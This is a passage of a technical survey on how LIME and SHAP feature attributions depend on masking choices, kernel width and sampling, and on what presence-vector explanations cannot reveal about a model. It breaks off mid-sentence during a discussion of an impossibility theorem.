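| Replacement | Value of each replaced pixel | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.9 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 3.6 |
| White | 1 | −0.4 |

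For the same model, photograph and superpixel, the three surrogates show no influence, a strong positive influence and a weak negative one, though each matches the model perfectly on its own masked images. The coefficients differ because each measures the superpixel's influence relative to a different replacement, and the user cannot tell from the number which replacement was used.

By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its mean colour. If a linear model's weights are all equal within a superpixel, the coefficient is zero even when the pixels differ, because deviations from an average add up to zero. A linear model that responds only to each region's overall brightness would therefore get a coefficient of zero for every region. Garreau and Mardaoui warn more generally that an important superpixel can have a coefficient near zero if its replacement resembles the original. Experiments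 are needed to measure the size of this effect in real networks.

Replacing superpixels with black similarly misses the influence of dark regions. In a test on a handwritten digit, Garreau and Mardaoui used a linear model with large weights in one corner of the image. The superpixel there was already black, so its coefficient was zero.

SHAP's scores for linear models have the same form. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the input columns are independent, column j gets w_j (x_j − E[x_j]), with the column's average in the role of the replacement. (They give the constant as the model's own intercept b. For the scores to add up to the output, it has to be b + Σ w_j E[x_j].)

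For text, rescaling the TF-IDF scores after each deletion adds a further factor to the coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau find that when the model is linear in these scores, the surrogate's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the model's weight for that word times the word's score in the full text.

For tabular data, *Explaining the Explainer* shows that when the model is linear, the surrogate's coefficient for each column is proportional to the model's slope in that column. The factor depends on the bin edges and the sampling, and Mardaoui and Garreau point out that some settings make the coefficient zero.

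Few models in use are linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well the linear formula for images works on other models. They replaced each network with a linear approximation, using its average slopes along a straight path between the photograph and the replacement image. The resulting scores are sums of integrated gradients, an older explanation method. On 1,000 small images and a network with one hidden layer, the five highest-ranking superpixels were nearly always the same as LIME's, with an overlap score of 0.99 out of 1. For the much larger InceptionV3 network and ordinary photographs, the overlap score fell to 0.35, meaning about half of each list of five matched. Random lists would score 0.05. The linear formula is a fair guide to which regions LIME will highlight in a simple network, and a rough one for a large network. It fails for random forests, because their slopes are zero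 almost everywhere.

### Kernel width

All the scores so far have used equal weights. LIME's kernel gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, and a smaller width ν strengthens this effect. (In the notation exp(−D²/σ²), σ² equals 2ν².) The choice of weights makes a large difference for "not bad honestly". Each row of the next table summarises the same eight outputs, with a fair coin toss deciding whether each word is kept or removed.

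| Presence vectors that count | not | bad | honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and texts with one word missing | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| All, with LIME's default kernel | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| All, with the Shapley kernel | 0.297 | −0.003 | 0.007 |
| All, equally | 0.295 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| Empty text and single words | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

The first row shows the limit of a very narrow kernel, where each coefficient equals the drop in output when only that word is deleted. The last row measures the effect of adding each word to an empty text. From the first row to the last, the score of "bad" goes from 0.40 to −0.40. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the kernel determines whether the explanation is about the review as written, fragments of it, or a mixture of both.

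The weighting matters less for photographs with many superpixels. With 60 superpixels, nearly all random samples have about half of them on, and switching one more on raises a sample's weight by only 5 or 6%, so the default coefficients are close to the equal-weight ones. In the three-word text, going from one word to two more than triples the weight, and going from two to three raises it by 31%.

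The text software draws samples of every length, so the kernel width can matter for long documents too. In one document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects. This default appears in the software as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100.

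*Regional Explanations* (2026) found the same instability in tables. The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the rows in a German credit dataset with 1,000 rows and 20 columns, then computed LIME coefficients for the remaining rows with two slightly different widths. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign, which is a high rate for a setting that most users never change. Coefficients close to zero change sign easily, so the percentage alone does not show how many strong effects reversed.

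The default width for tables is ¾√d, where d is the number of columns. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this is too large to be local, and the kernel formula supports this. The squared distance between two presence vectors in a table is the number of components that differ, so a row that shares no bins with the explained row has a squared distance of d. Its weight is exp(−8/9), or 0.41, for any number of columns. Each of the most distant rows therefore counts about two fifths as much as the nearest, and there are far more distant rows than near ones.

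Some variants of LIME choose the kernel width automatically. OptiLIME, one of those that Knab and colleagues review, balances stable explanations against a close fit. This removes an arbitrary default, but a stable, well-fitting average over fragments of a review still doesn't measure the effect of deleting one word from the full review. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats each kernel as defining a different method, which seems the better way to think about them.

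Averaging over many masked inputs can make the scores less sensitive to errors in the model's outputs. Lin and colleagues calculated limits on this sensitivity, measuring total change as the square root of the sum of squared changes. With ten components, the total change in the scores is at most 3.3 times the total change in the outputs for single deletions, 0.45 times for Shapley values and 0.06 times for Banzhaf values. Each single-deletion score relies on only two outputs, so one odd output can spoil it, while a Banzhaf value spreads its weight over all 1,024. The advantage disappears if every output can be wrong by the same maximum amount, because all three methods then have the same bound.

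### How many samples fall in each box

For tables, the number of sampled rows with each presence vector acts as another set of weights. Sokol and Flach solved the least-squares problem for two columns to show how. Let n11 be the number of rows that share both bins with the explained row, n10 the number that share only the first, n01 only the second and n00 neither, with n as the total. The constant θ0 and the coefficients θ1 and θ2 then satisfy three equations:

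θ0 + θ1 (n11 + n10)/n + θ2 (n11 + n01)/n = average output of all rows

θ0 + θ1 + θ2 · n11/(n11 + n10) = average output of rows sharing the first bin

θ0 + θ1 · n11/(n11 + n01) + θ2 = average output of rows sharing the second bin

Suppose a model rates food products by sugar and fat. It returns 0.9 for products in the same sugar bin and the same fat bin as the explained product, and 0.1 for all others. With four bins per column and equal numbers of rows in all sixteen combinations of bins, the sugar coefficient is 0.2. If we merge the three other bins in each column into one and sample the four resulting combinations equally, the coefficient doubles to 0.4, although the model, the explained product and its bins are the same. The cuts between the other bins don't change any row's presence vector, but in LIME they affect how often each vector appears in the sample. For the explained product,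 moving sugar out of its bin lowers the output by 0.8 in both cases.

If the surrogate has a constant, as LIME's usually does, rows that share neither bin with the explained row can influence the coefficients as well as the constant, because those rows enter the average in the first equation. Sokol and Flach also conclude that such rows can influence only the constant, which is wrong for this kind of surrogate. In the version with two bins per column, raising the model's output for these rows from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the sugar coefficient from 0.4 to 0.2. The correction matters in practice because most of LIME's samples share few or no bins with the explained row.

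Their main point stands, and they use it to show how someone could manipulate an explanation. They bin the same 24 data points in two ways, one of which follows the model's decision boundary much more closely. After they add three points to each of two boxes in the second version, the proportions n11/(n11 + n10) and n11/(n11 + n01) are 1/2 and 1/3 in both. A surrogate without a constant depends only on these proportions and on the average outputs in the second and third equations. If they place the added points so that the averages also match, the two explanations are identical. Anyone who controls the sample can therefore change the coefficients without changing the model.

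## Does switching a component off remove its information?

Users read a coefficient as the contribution of a component. This is correct only if the reconstruction map removes the component's information from the input and adds nothing else. If some of the information survives, the output changes too little and the coefficient is too close to zero. If the replacement value carries a signal of its own, the coefficient partly measures how the model reacts to black squares or mask tokens. Both errors follow from the coefficient's formula for linear models, but researchers have had to measure them for deep networks.

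### Information that survives

Under Covert and colleagues' definition, if removal is complete, two inputs that differ only in their switched-off components give the same model output. Painting part of an image black passes this test, because a black square looks the same whatever was under it. Blurring fails, and Covert and colleagues note that large, soft shapes such as mountains remain visible. LIME for tables also fails, because it replaces a value only with values from other bins. If a product has 70 g of sugar and its bin runs from 40 g to 80 g, no replacement falls in that range, so the original bin can be identified from the gap.

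LIME's default for images also fails this check, because it fills each switched-off region with the region's average colour, which is computed from the pixels being replaced. Covert and colleagues don't list this case because they describe LIME as filling regions with a fixed colour such as grey.

How much information remains depends on the picture. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a neural network classified as "Eskimo dog", divided it into 11 regions and replaced all but one.

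| Replacement in ten of the eleven regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% |
| Mean colour of each region | 78% |
| A different random colour for each region | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

The same region stayed visible every time, so that region cannot explain the differences. Sokol and Flach point to two other causes. A region with little variation in colour, such as an out-of-focus background, looks almost the same after its colours are averaged. Where the regions follow the edges of objects, neighbouring patches of different colours preserve those edges. Random colours remove the original colours but keep the outlines. Black hides the borders between absent regions, but not those between absent and visible regions.

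The 15% for black does not prove that the information was gone, because a black surround might also push the network towards another class. In an earlier version of this test, in *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), the network's top two predictions under black were Siberian husky and chihuahua. The image still contained enough evidence for a dog, but the predicted breed had changed.

Sokol and Flach then tested photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They resized square photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and divided each into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 regions, using an algorithm that groups pixels by colour. For every number of absent regions, from none to all, they drew 100 random selections and ran the Inception v3 network on the masked images. They compared eleven ways of colouring the absent regions: six fixed colours, the mean colour and four random schemes.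 They measured the squared difference between the probability of the original top class before and after masking. For the dog photograph, this squared difference would be 0.004 with the mean colour, 0.08 with random patches and 0.48 with black.

The mean colour changed the output less than the other ten schemes, which were almost indistinguishable on average. The gap widened as the number of regions rose from 5 to 40, because small regions tend to be even in colour. Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid the mean colour. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't identify a good replacement. The measure records only how far the output moved, not the cause, so a colour that adds misleading information can score as well as one that only hides the region.

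Sometimes no flat colour hides what a region contained. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fills on a photograph of the class "band-aid", including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring regions. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid first. A fill can fail because it resembles the original colour, or because the region's shape reveals what was there, since a plain patch with the outline of a band-aid still looks a lot like one.

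### Snow behind the husky

The best-known demonstration of LIME on images involves snow, which is close to a worst case for replacing parts of an image with the mean colour. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

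They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
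| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Sokol and Flach doubt the explanations in this study. They argue that if LIME replaces a patch of snow with its mean colour, the off-white patch still resembles snow, so LIME is likely to miss the change in the classifier's output.

If that argument is right, LIME should miss snow, but the explanations in the published study led nearly all the students to name it. When turning a snow region off barely changes the output, the region gets a coefficient near zero and LIME does not highlight it. LIME would wrongly highlight snow only if replacing the snow lowered the "wolf" output of a classifier that ignored snow, and a patch that still looks like snow is unlikely to do that. The classifier's predictions on the 60 other photographs also followed the background, which is independent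 evidence that it used the background.

The study may not have used the mean colour, since the 2016 paper describes an absent region as "grayed out". If that means one fixed grey, white snow changed a good deal when it was switched off, and the objection does not apply.

The objection is a reason to distrust a blank result. If LIME fills switched-off regions with their mean colour and doesn't highlight the snow, the model may still depend on the snow.

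The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. The same students answered the same questions twice about the same ten photographs, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. And because Ribeiro and colleagues planted the fault themselves, the experiment tests whether people notice a fault when an explanation shows it. It doesn't measure how often LIME shows the real fault.

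### Signals that the replacement adds

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the errors that replacement values cause "missingness bias". They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares. They mainly tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it.

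When half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Jain and colleagues remark that "crossword puzzle" is not an unreasonable label for a picture covered in black squares, but the label has nothing to do with the flatworm.

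The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, so losing important content does not explain the drift. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new classes were largely unrelated to the original ones. Other flat or random colours and several other convolutional networks gave similar results. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but it also left more of the original information in place, since people could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph.

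To see how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same photographs with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranking squares for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. Sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement, since each explanation estimated 196 coefficients from 1,000 masked images. Even so, the result is a useful correction to Sokol and Flach's ImageNet averages, in which one flat colour looked as good as another. Two colours can disturb the output equally on average and still produce different rankings for a particular photograph.

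Their other test blacked out the highest-ranking squares and checked how soon the prediction changed. It should change sooner when the squares come from a good explanation's list than from a random one. For ResNet-50, it made little difference whether the list came from LIME on the same network, LIME on a copy trained with a different random seed, LIME on a completely different network, or chance. This doesn't show that LIME's lists were random, because black squares might change the prediction wherever they are, in which case good and bad lists would give similar results. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the explanations because it doesn't depend on this test.

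The networks in these experiments date mostly from the mid-2010s, but the problem also occurs in newer models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found it in a vision transformer they had trained to recognise brain tumours. The model correctly reported a tumour in one complete scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible, the model changed its prediction to "healthy".

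An invented example shows how such a shift enters the coefficients. Suppose a scan has ten regions and the tumour is in one of them. The model's tumour score rises by 3 when that region is present and falls by 0.4 for every region that is black. A linear surrogate fits this model perfectly, with a coefficient of 3.4 for the tumour region and 0.4 for each of the nine harmless regions. The harmless regions' coefficients add up to 3.6, more than the tumour region's, and the user can't detect this problem by checking how well the surrogate fits.

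Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias, as Jain and colleagues did before them, by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

bias = Σ p′(c) · log [ p′(c) / p(c) ], summed over all classes c

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p′(c) is the share of masked inputs that it assigns to c. The bias is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the shares are the same. If the model classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

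The measure can miss changes caused by masking. If masking flips a hundred predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and another hundred the other way, the bias is still zero because the totals match. The bias can also be high when masking works as intended. If 60% of patients are healthy and a masked scan contains no information, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of 0.51. A high value is therefore a reason to look closer, but it can't separate the effect of black pixels from the effect of losing evidence.

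### What the repairs change

Researchers have tried to fix removal by changing the replacement, the model or the model's outputs. Some of these fixes mean the user is explaining a different model, and all of them change what the coefficients measure.

| Repair | Is the explained object still the deployed model? | Question behind a coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Yes, but a second model supplies the fill | What if this region contained a plausible continuation of its surroundings? |
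| Marginal averaging | Yes | What if this value came from other rows, whatever the remaining columns contain? |
| Conditional averaging | Yes, if the averages are accurate | What does this value add to what the other components already reveal? |
| Dropping tokens | Yes, if the deployed model is a transformer | What if the network processed the image without these patches? |
| Retraining with masks | No, unless the retrained model replaces it | What would a model trained on incomplete inputs predict? |
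| Output calibration | No, it is the deployed model plus a correction | Which prediction for the complete input does this output point to? |

### Inpainting

An inpainting model fills a hole in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced LIME-G, which changes LIME only by filling absent regions with inpainting. Lindl and colleagues updated the idea with a newer inpainting model, LaMa, which they chose over slower diffusion models because LIME needs many masked images per explanation. With LaMa, the explanation of the band-aid photograph finally ranked the band-aid first.

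Lindl and colleagues checked how realistic the fills were by making five masked versions of each of 10,000 photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a neural network's activations on two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's mean colour 30.5 and the older inpainting of LIME-G 56.5. A generated fill can be less realistic than a flat one, at least by this measure.

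But a low distance does not show that the information is gone. An inpainting model that restored every absent region perfectly would have a distance near zero and remove no information. In a photograph of three rose hips, for example, the mask did not quite cover the fruit, and LaMa rebuilt them from their still-visible rims. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But the wider mask also erases a strip of the neighbouring regions, which the presence vector still marks as present.

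A wider mask would not help with snow. A patch of snow usually has more snow around it, so a good inpainting model would put snow back, and the "wolf" output would barely change. The deployed classifier still produces every output, but the coefficient also depends on what the inpainting model learned about backgrounds.

### Averaging over plausible values

A single fill is one guess about what could have been there. SHAP averages over many possible values instead. Covert and colleagues distinguish two main versions. Here S is the set of components that are on, x_S their values in the explained input, and X_rest the values of the others:

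marginal: F(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with X_rest drawn from the data regardless of x_S

conditional: F(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version is SHAP's simplification for independent columns. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with x_S. The two can differ greatly when the components depend on each other.

Suppose two invented loan models are applied to data with two columns, "has a job" and "has a salary". Half of the applicants have both, and the other half have neither. The first model approves anyone with a job and never uses the salary column. The second approves only applicants with both. The two models therefore make the same decision for every applicant in the data. For an applicant who has both, the Shapley values are as follows.

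| | Model that uses only the job column | Model that requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | job 0.5, salary 0 | job 0.25, salary 0.25 |
| Conditional | job 0.25, salary 0.25 | job 0.25, salary 0.25 |

The marginal values differ between the two models because they depend on the models' outputs for people with a job and no salary. Nobody in the data fits that description, so those outputs may be arbitrary. The conditional values avoid such cases, but they give half the credit to a column that the first model never uses, because having a salary reveals that the applicant has a job.

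Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version and argue that only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* also favours it, arguing that baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. These arguments are convincing if the user wants to know how much information each component carries about the output. They are irrelevant to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the salary column at all. For that question, the marginal result for the first model is correct and the conditional result is misleading.

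By design, switching a component off with conditional averaging also removes only the information that the remaining components don't reveal. That can be very little for a patch of snow or a word that the rest of the sentence makes obvious.

The conditional average is hard to calculate because a dataset may contain no other row with the same values in the remaining columns. Inpainting can be a rough substitute, using one plausible fill instead of an average. For decision trees, one version of SHAP follows both branches wherever a split depends on an absent column, and weights each by the share of the data that took it. Other methods train a second model to estimate the average output of f from the visible components alone. They then query this second model instead of f, so its errors also affect the explanation. Kernel SHAP's software uses the marginal version by default.

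### Dropping tokens and retraining

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers with a label for its position. It processes the tokens as a set, which can be any size, so Jain and colleagues could remove patches without replacing them. They deleted those patches' tokens and left the position labels of the remaining tokens unchanged.

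On ImageNet this worked well. With half of the patches removed, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations for the transformer also passed the test that its explanations for ResNet-50 had failed. Removing the squares that LIME ranked highest for the transformer changed its predictions sooner than removing random squares or those ranked highest for ResNet-50. Part of the gain comes from the architecture, since the transformer was also affected much less than ResNet-50 when the researchers painted patches black.

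Sridhar and colleagues got less encouraging results, which show that a model can accept an input with gaps without handling the gaps neutrally. They altered a medical vision transformer to ignore absent patches, following Jain and colleagues, but on one imaging dataset the bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees that has built-in handling of missing values. On two of their three tabular datasets, this handling produced more bias than filling in averages did.

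Dropping tokens can also leave information behind. The position labels of the remaining tokens show which ones are missing, so if the missing region matches an object's shape, a rough outline of the object survives. The method also requires access to the network's internals. If the deployed model is a ResNet, an explanation of a transformer trained for the same task describes a different model.

Retraining is an option for any architecture. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of their networks on images with half of the patches missing. The new ResNet-50 no longer changed its predictions so quickly, and LIME's explanations of it clearly beat random ones. But the new network has different weights, and Jain and colleagues warn that what an explanation finds in it may not hold for the original. The two ResNet-50s, for example, behaved very differently on masked images.

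According to Covert and colleagues, when a classifier is trained in the usual way but with some components missing, its output on a masked input approximates the probability of each class given the visible components. This probability is meaningful, but it describes how the visible components relate to the true label, not how the original model used them. The simplest solution is to deploy the retrained network, if it is accurate enough, and explain that network instead of the original.

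### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the scores that a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities, and applies a linear correction:

R(s) = W·s + b

The vector s contains the m class scores, W is an m × m table of numbers, and b has m more. For a model with four classes, there are 20 numbers to fit. The fitting procedure masks training inputs at random and adjusts W and b until the corrected scores on the masked inputs match, as closely as possible, the class the model predicted for the complete input. The problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. The test runs took five seconds or less.

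The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. In the invented brain scan, a single correction would multiply the model's one tumour score by a constant and add another constant. The coefficients of 3.4 and 0.4 would change by the same factor, so the harmless regions' coefficients would still add up to more than the tumour's. With a separate correction for each number of black regions, MCal could add back 0.4 per black region, leaving coefficients of 3 for the tumour and 0 everywhere else.

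The researchers tested MCal on eight medical datasets with a vision transformer, the language model Llama 3.1 8B and XGBoost. On one imaging dataset, MCal lowered the KL measure from 0.170 to 0.009, while replacing black with the dataset's average colour lowered it only to 0.097. On one of the three tabular datasets, MCal lowered it from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining reached about 0.006 on all three tabular datasets and 0.0007 on brain scans, but it left the measure at 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions.

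This comparison somewhat favors MCal, which used ten or sixteen corrections, one for each level of masking, while retraining produced a single model. With only one correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tables, retraining sometimes did better than MCal. The result still matters because a few numbers fitted in seconds did about as well as retraining a whole network. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial shift in the outputs, and that the model has not necessarily lost the ability to use the visible evidence.

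It is harder to establish whether the explanations improve. Sridhar and colleagues kept only the brain-scan regions that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, and found that the model retained more of its original confidence with MCal. But the procedure fits MCal to restore the original prediction on masked inputs, so it should do well on this test even if the ranking of the regions is no better. Some training masks also hide the tumour itself, and the procedure still pulls the corrected output towards "tumour", which can weaken the drop in output that an explanation is supposed to detect.

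In a case study with GPT-4o mini, the corrected explanation of an exam question gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine). Hematuria is a typical sign of harm from the drug cyclophosphamide, one of the possible answers. Sridhar and colleagues call the increase potentially meaningful and ask for medical experts to check it. An expert could confirm that the word is medically relevant, but that would not show whether the uncorrected model relied on it.

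MCal also requires the scores for each class, which some commercial services don't provide. Someone who can only send images and read a probability can still repeat the colour comparison on a single photograph by running LIME with black, white and grey fills on the same presence vectors. If a region's rank changes with the colour, its coefficient depends heavily on the fill. Agreement between the colours is weaker evidence that the fill doesn't matter, because every flat colour preserves the region's outline. In the band-aid photograph, the band-aid was not the most important region under any of the eight fills.

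## What can a presence vector never reveal about the model?

An explanation based on presence vectors could miss the reason for a prediction even if switching a component off removed all its information and added nothing, and the software could try every vector. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they noted that the presence or absence of image regions cannot explain why a model would label sepia-toned photographs "retro".

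Sepia tone is a property of the whole picture. If the model only checks whether the visible parts are brownish, one remaining region is enough, so switching off the others changes nothing and every coefficient is practically zero. If the model responds to the share of the picture that is sepia, each region gets a coefficient in proportion to its area, and the largest region gets the largest coefficient whatever it shows. A user might conclude from the first explanation that the model ignores the photograph, and from the second that it relies on the sky, if the sky is the largest region. To find the real reason, the user would have to show the model the same photograph in full colour, which no presence vector can produce.

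### Two models, one explanation

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let M be the set of all inputs that the reconstruction map h_x can produce from the 2^d presence vectors. Suppose two models, f₁ and f₂, give the same output for every input in M. Then, for every presence vector z,

f₁(h_x(z)) = f₂(h_x(z))

The regression uses nothing else about the models, so the same sample of presence vectors yields the same coefficients for both. The argument also holds for Shapley values with fixed replacement values, for more complicated surrogates, and even for a table of all 2^d outputs. Outside M, the two models can differ in any way. One could be a trained classifier, and the other a lookup table that stores the classifier's answers for the masked versions of one photograph and returns a random answer for every other picture.

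More samples don't help, because they all come from M. A model may behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones by accident, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can also build a model to do this deliberately.

For tables, the masked rows may cover almost every possible row, in which case two models that agree on all of them are nearly the same. But the surrogate fits averages over random draws, so two models can disagree on many rows and still get the same explanation if their averages match.

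For images, M is tiny compared with the set of possible inputs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* used the original LIME software, which by default divided a photograph into 50 regions, giving 2^50, or about 10^15, masked images. There are about 10^362,507 possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and M normally contains just one real photograph, the original.

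LIME's 1,000 queries cover about one trillionth of M and rarely include very light or very heavy masking. Each of the 50 regions has an equal chance of being kept or masked, so about 97% of the samples keep between 18 and 32 regions. A run has only about a 1% chance of including even one image with 40 or more regions intact. Using smaller regions makes M larger, but *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) found that the model's outputs then vary less across the sample, and that the explanations become more confused as the number of regions rises from 50 to 200.

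### Changes that no presence vector makes

A presence vector for a text or an image can only remove parts of x. Deleting words from "Dog bites man" gives eight texts, counting the original and the empty one, and "Man bites dog" isn't among them.

The order of a model's inputs can greatly affect its prediction. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that reads a patient's tests and medications as a sequence and predicts whether the hospital stay will last at least three days. For one patient, the model predicted a shorter stay, but shuffling the sequence without changing any entry often switched the prediction to a longer one. Methods that keep the order fixed can't separate the effect of a high test result from the effect of getting it on the day of admission.

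In one toy case, presence vectors hide the effect of order completely. Someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves have value only as a pair. Removing items never puts a hat after the bag or turns the gloves into a pair, so all 64 subsets are worth 0, and so is every Shapley value. If the bag came first, the same six items would be worth 9. OrdShap solves this by rearranging the items before removing any, and it gives each item a score for each position. This takes far more queries because six items have 720 orders, so in practice OrdShap has to estimate the scores.

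A presence vector also can't show what happens when one word replaces another. Suppose a hiring model gives "He led the team" a score of 0.7, which stays the same when "He" is removed but drops to 0.5 when "She" replaces it. If removing "He" has no effect in the other masked texts either, its coefficient is zero, and an auditor looking for discrimination finds nothing. LIME for tables does try other values, but it records them all as "absent".

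A presence vector also can't show how the model would respond to something added to the input, because it only keeps or removes what is already there. If a spam filter lets through every message that contains the word "invoice", the explanation of a blocked message without that word can't reveal the loophole.

A presence vector marks each part of an input as on or off, so it can't represent changes in between. A model might change its diagnosis when a whole scan gets 5% darker, but painting regions black doesn't test this, because it makes a much larger change and only to parts of the scan.

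We also can't learn from a region's coefficient what in the region mattered. If a mole lies within one superpixel, a model that reacts to its colour and a model that reacts to its ragged border can both get the same coefficient. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists this among LIME's weaknesses. It lets users draw the regions by hand, which helps when the automatic borders are poor, for example around a zebra's stripes, but each hand-drawn region is still turned on or off as a whole.

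The sepia problem applies to any global property of an image, including some that are not visible. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Simple classifiers trained on those numbers could often identify how strongly a photograph had been compressed. For some networks trained on pairs of images and text, the classifiers chose the correct level out of six more than 80% of the time. These traces also affected object recognition, helping or hurting it depending on whether images of the same object had been processed in the same way.

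In another test, the researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifiers were right more than 20% of the time for every network trained on images and text, and more than 30% for some. That is far from reliable, but it shows that a thin border can carry traces of the camera. If such a trace runs through the whole picture, switching off some regions leaves it in the others.

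### Evidence that is absent

Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example includes "no fatigue" as evidence against the diagnosis. This works if the patient's record has a fatigue field with the value "no". To switch this component off, h_x must change the value to "yes" or "unknown", and the two replacements test different things.

The absence of a symptom is harder to switch off in free text. If a doctor's note contains the words "no fever", deleting both leaves a note that doesn't mention fever, which the model may treat the same as the original. Deleting only "no" turns the phrase into a report of fever. If the note never mentions fever, there is nothing to delete, even though the missing symptom may have determined the prediction. Turning off a switch for "fever is absent" would mean adding a fever to the note, and someone would have to decide how high it was and when it started.

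Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They say that part of a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers that part's activation. For example, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of features typical of other breeds. Photographs of Irish setters rarely contain those features, so explanations of these photographs can't highlight them.

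To check how common this is, they pasted a small patch into one corner of each of the images that most strongly activated each unit in a late layer of a network. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it suppressed the unit. The random patches disturbed the images too, so most of the drop to 0.03 must come from what the chosen patches showed.

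In a second experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. The network learned to rely on the patch. They then trained another version with a penalty for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The share of the explanation that fell on the patch dropped from 40% to 8%, and the fault seemed largely fixed. But the new network had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions in photographs without a patch, but only 17% when a patch was present.

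An explanation of a malignant lesion without a patch can't reveal this. Hesse and colleagues instead explain the "malignant" score for a photograph with a patch, where the patch counts against the diagnosis. LIME can do the same, since the patch is then a component it can switch off. When Hesse and colleagues also penalised this second effect during training, the network recognised 43% of the malignant lesions with a patch, which is better but still poor. Their method also requires a photograph that contains the patch, so an analyst who doesn't suspect the patch has to search through many inputs from other classes.

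### The impossibility theorem

These examples depend on inputs that the explanation method never tries. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that also applies when the method tries a wide range of inputs. In their setting, a user sees a feature's score for one input x and must choose between two descriptions of the model, for instance that its output rises or that it falls as the feature increases. Both descriptions cover only changes of at most δ in the feature around x.

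The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for x minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal averaging have both properties.

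There are two assumptions:

1. The feature varies continuously around x, and some of the baseline's values lie outside the window.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, every rule for choosing between the descriptions from the scores satisfies

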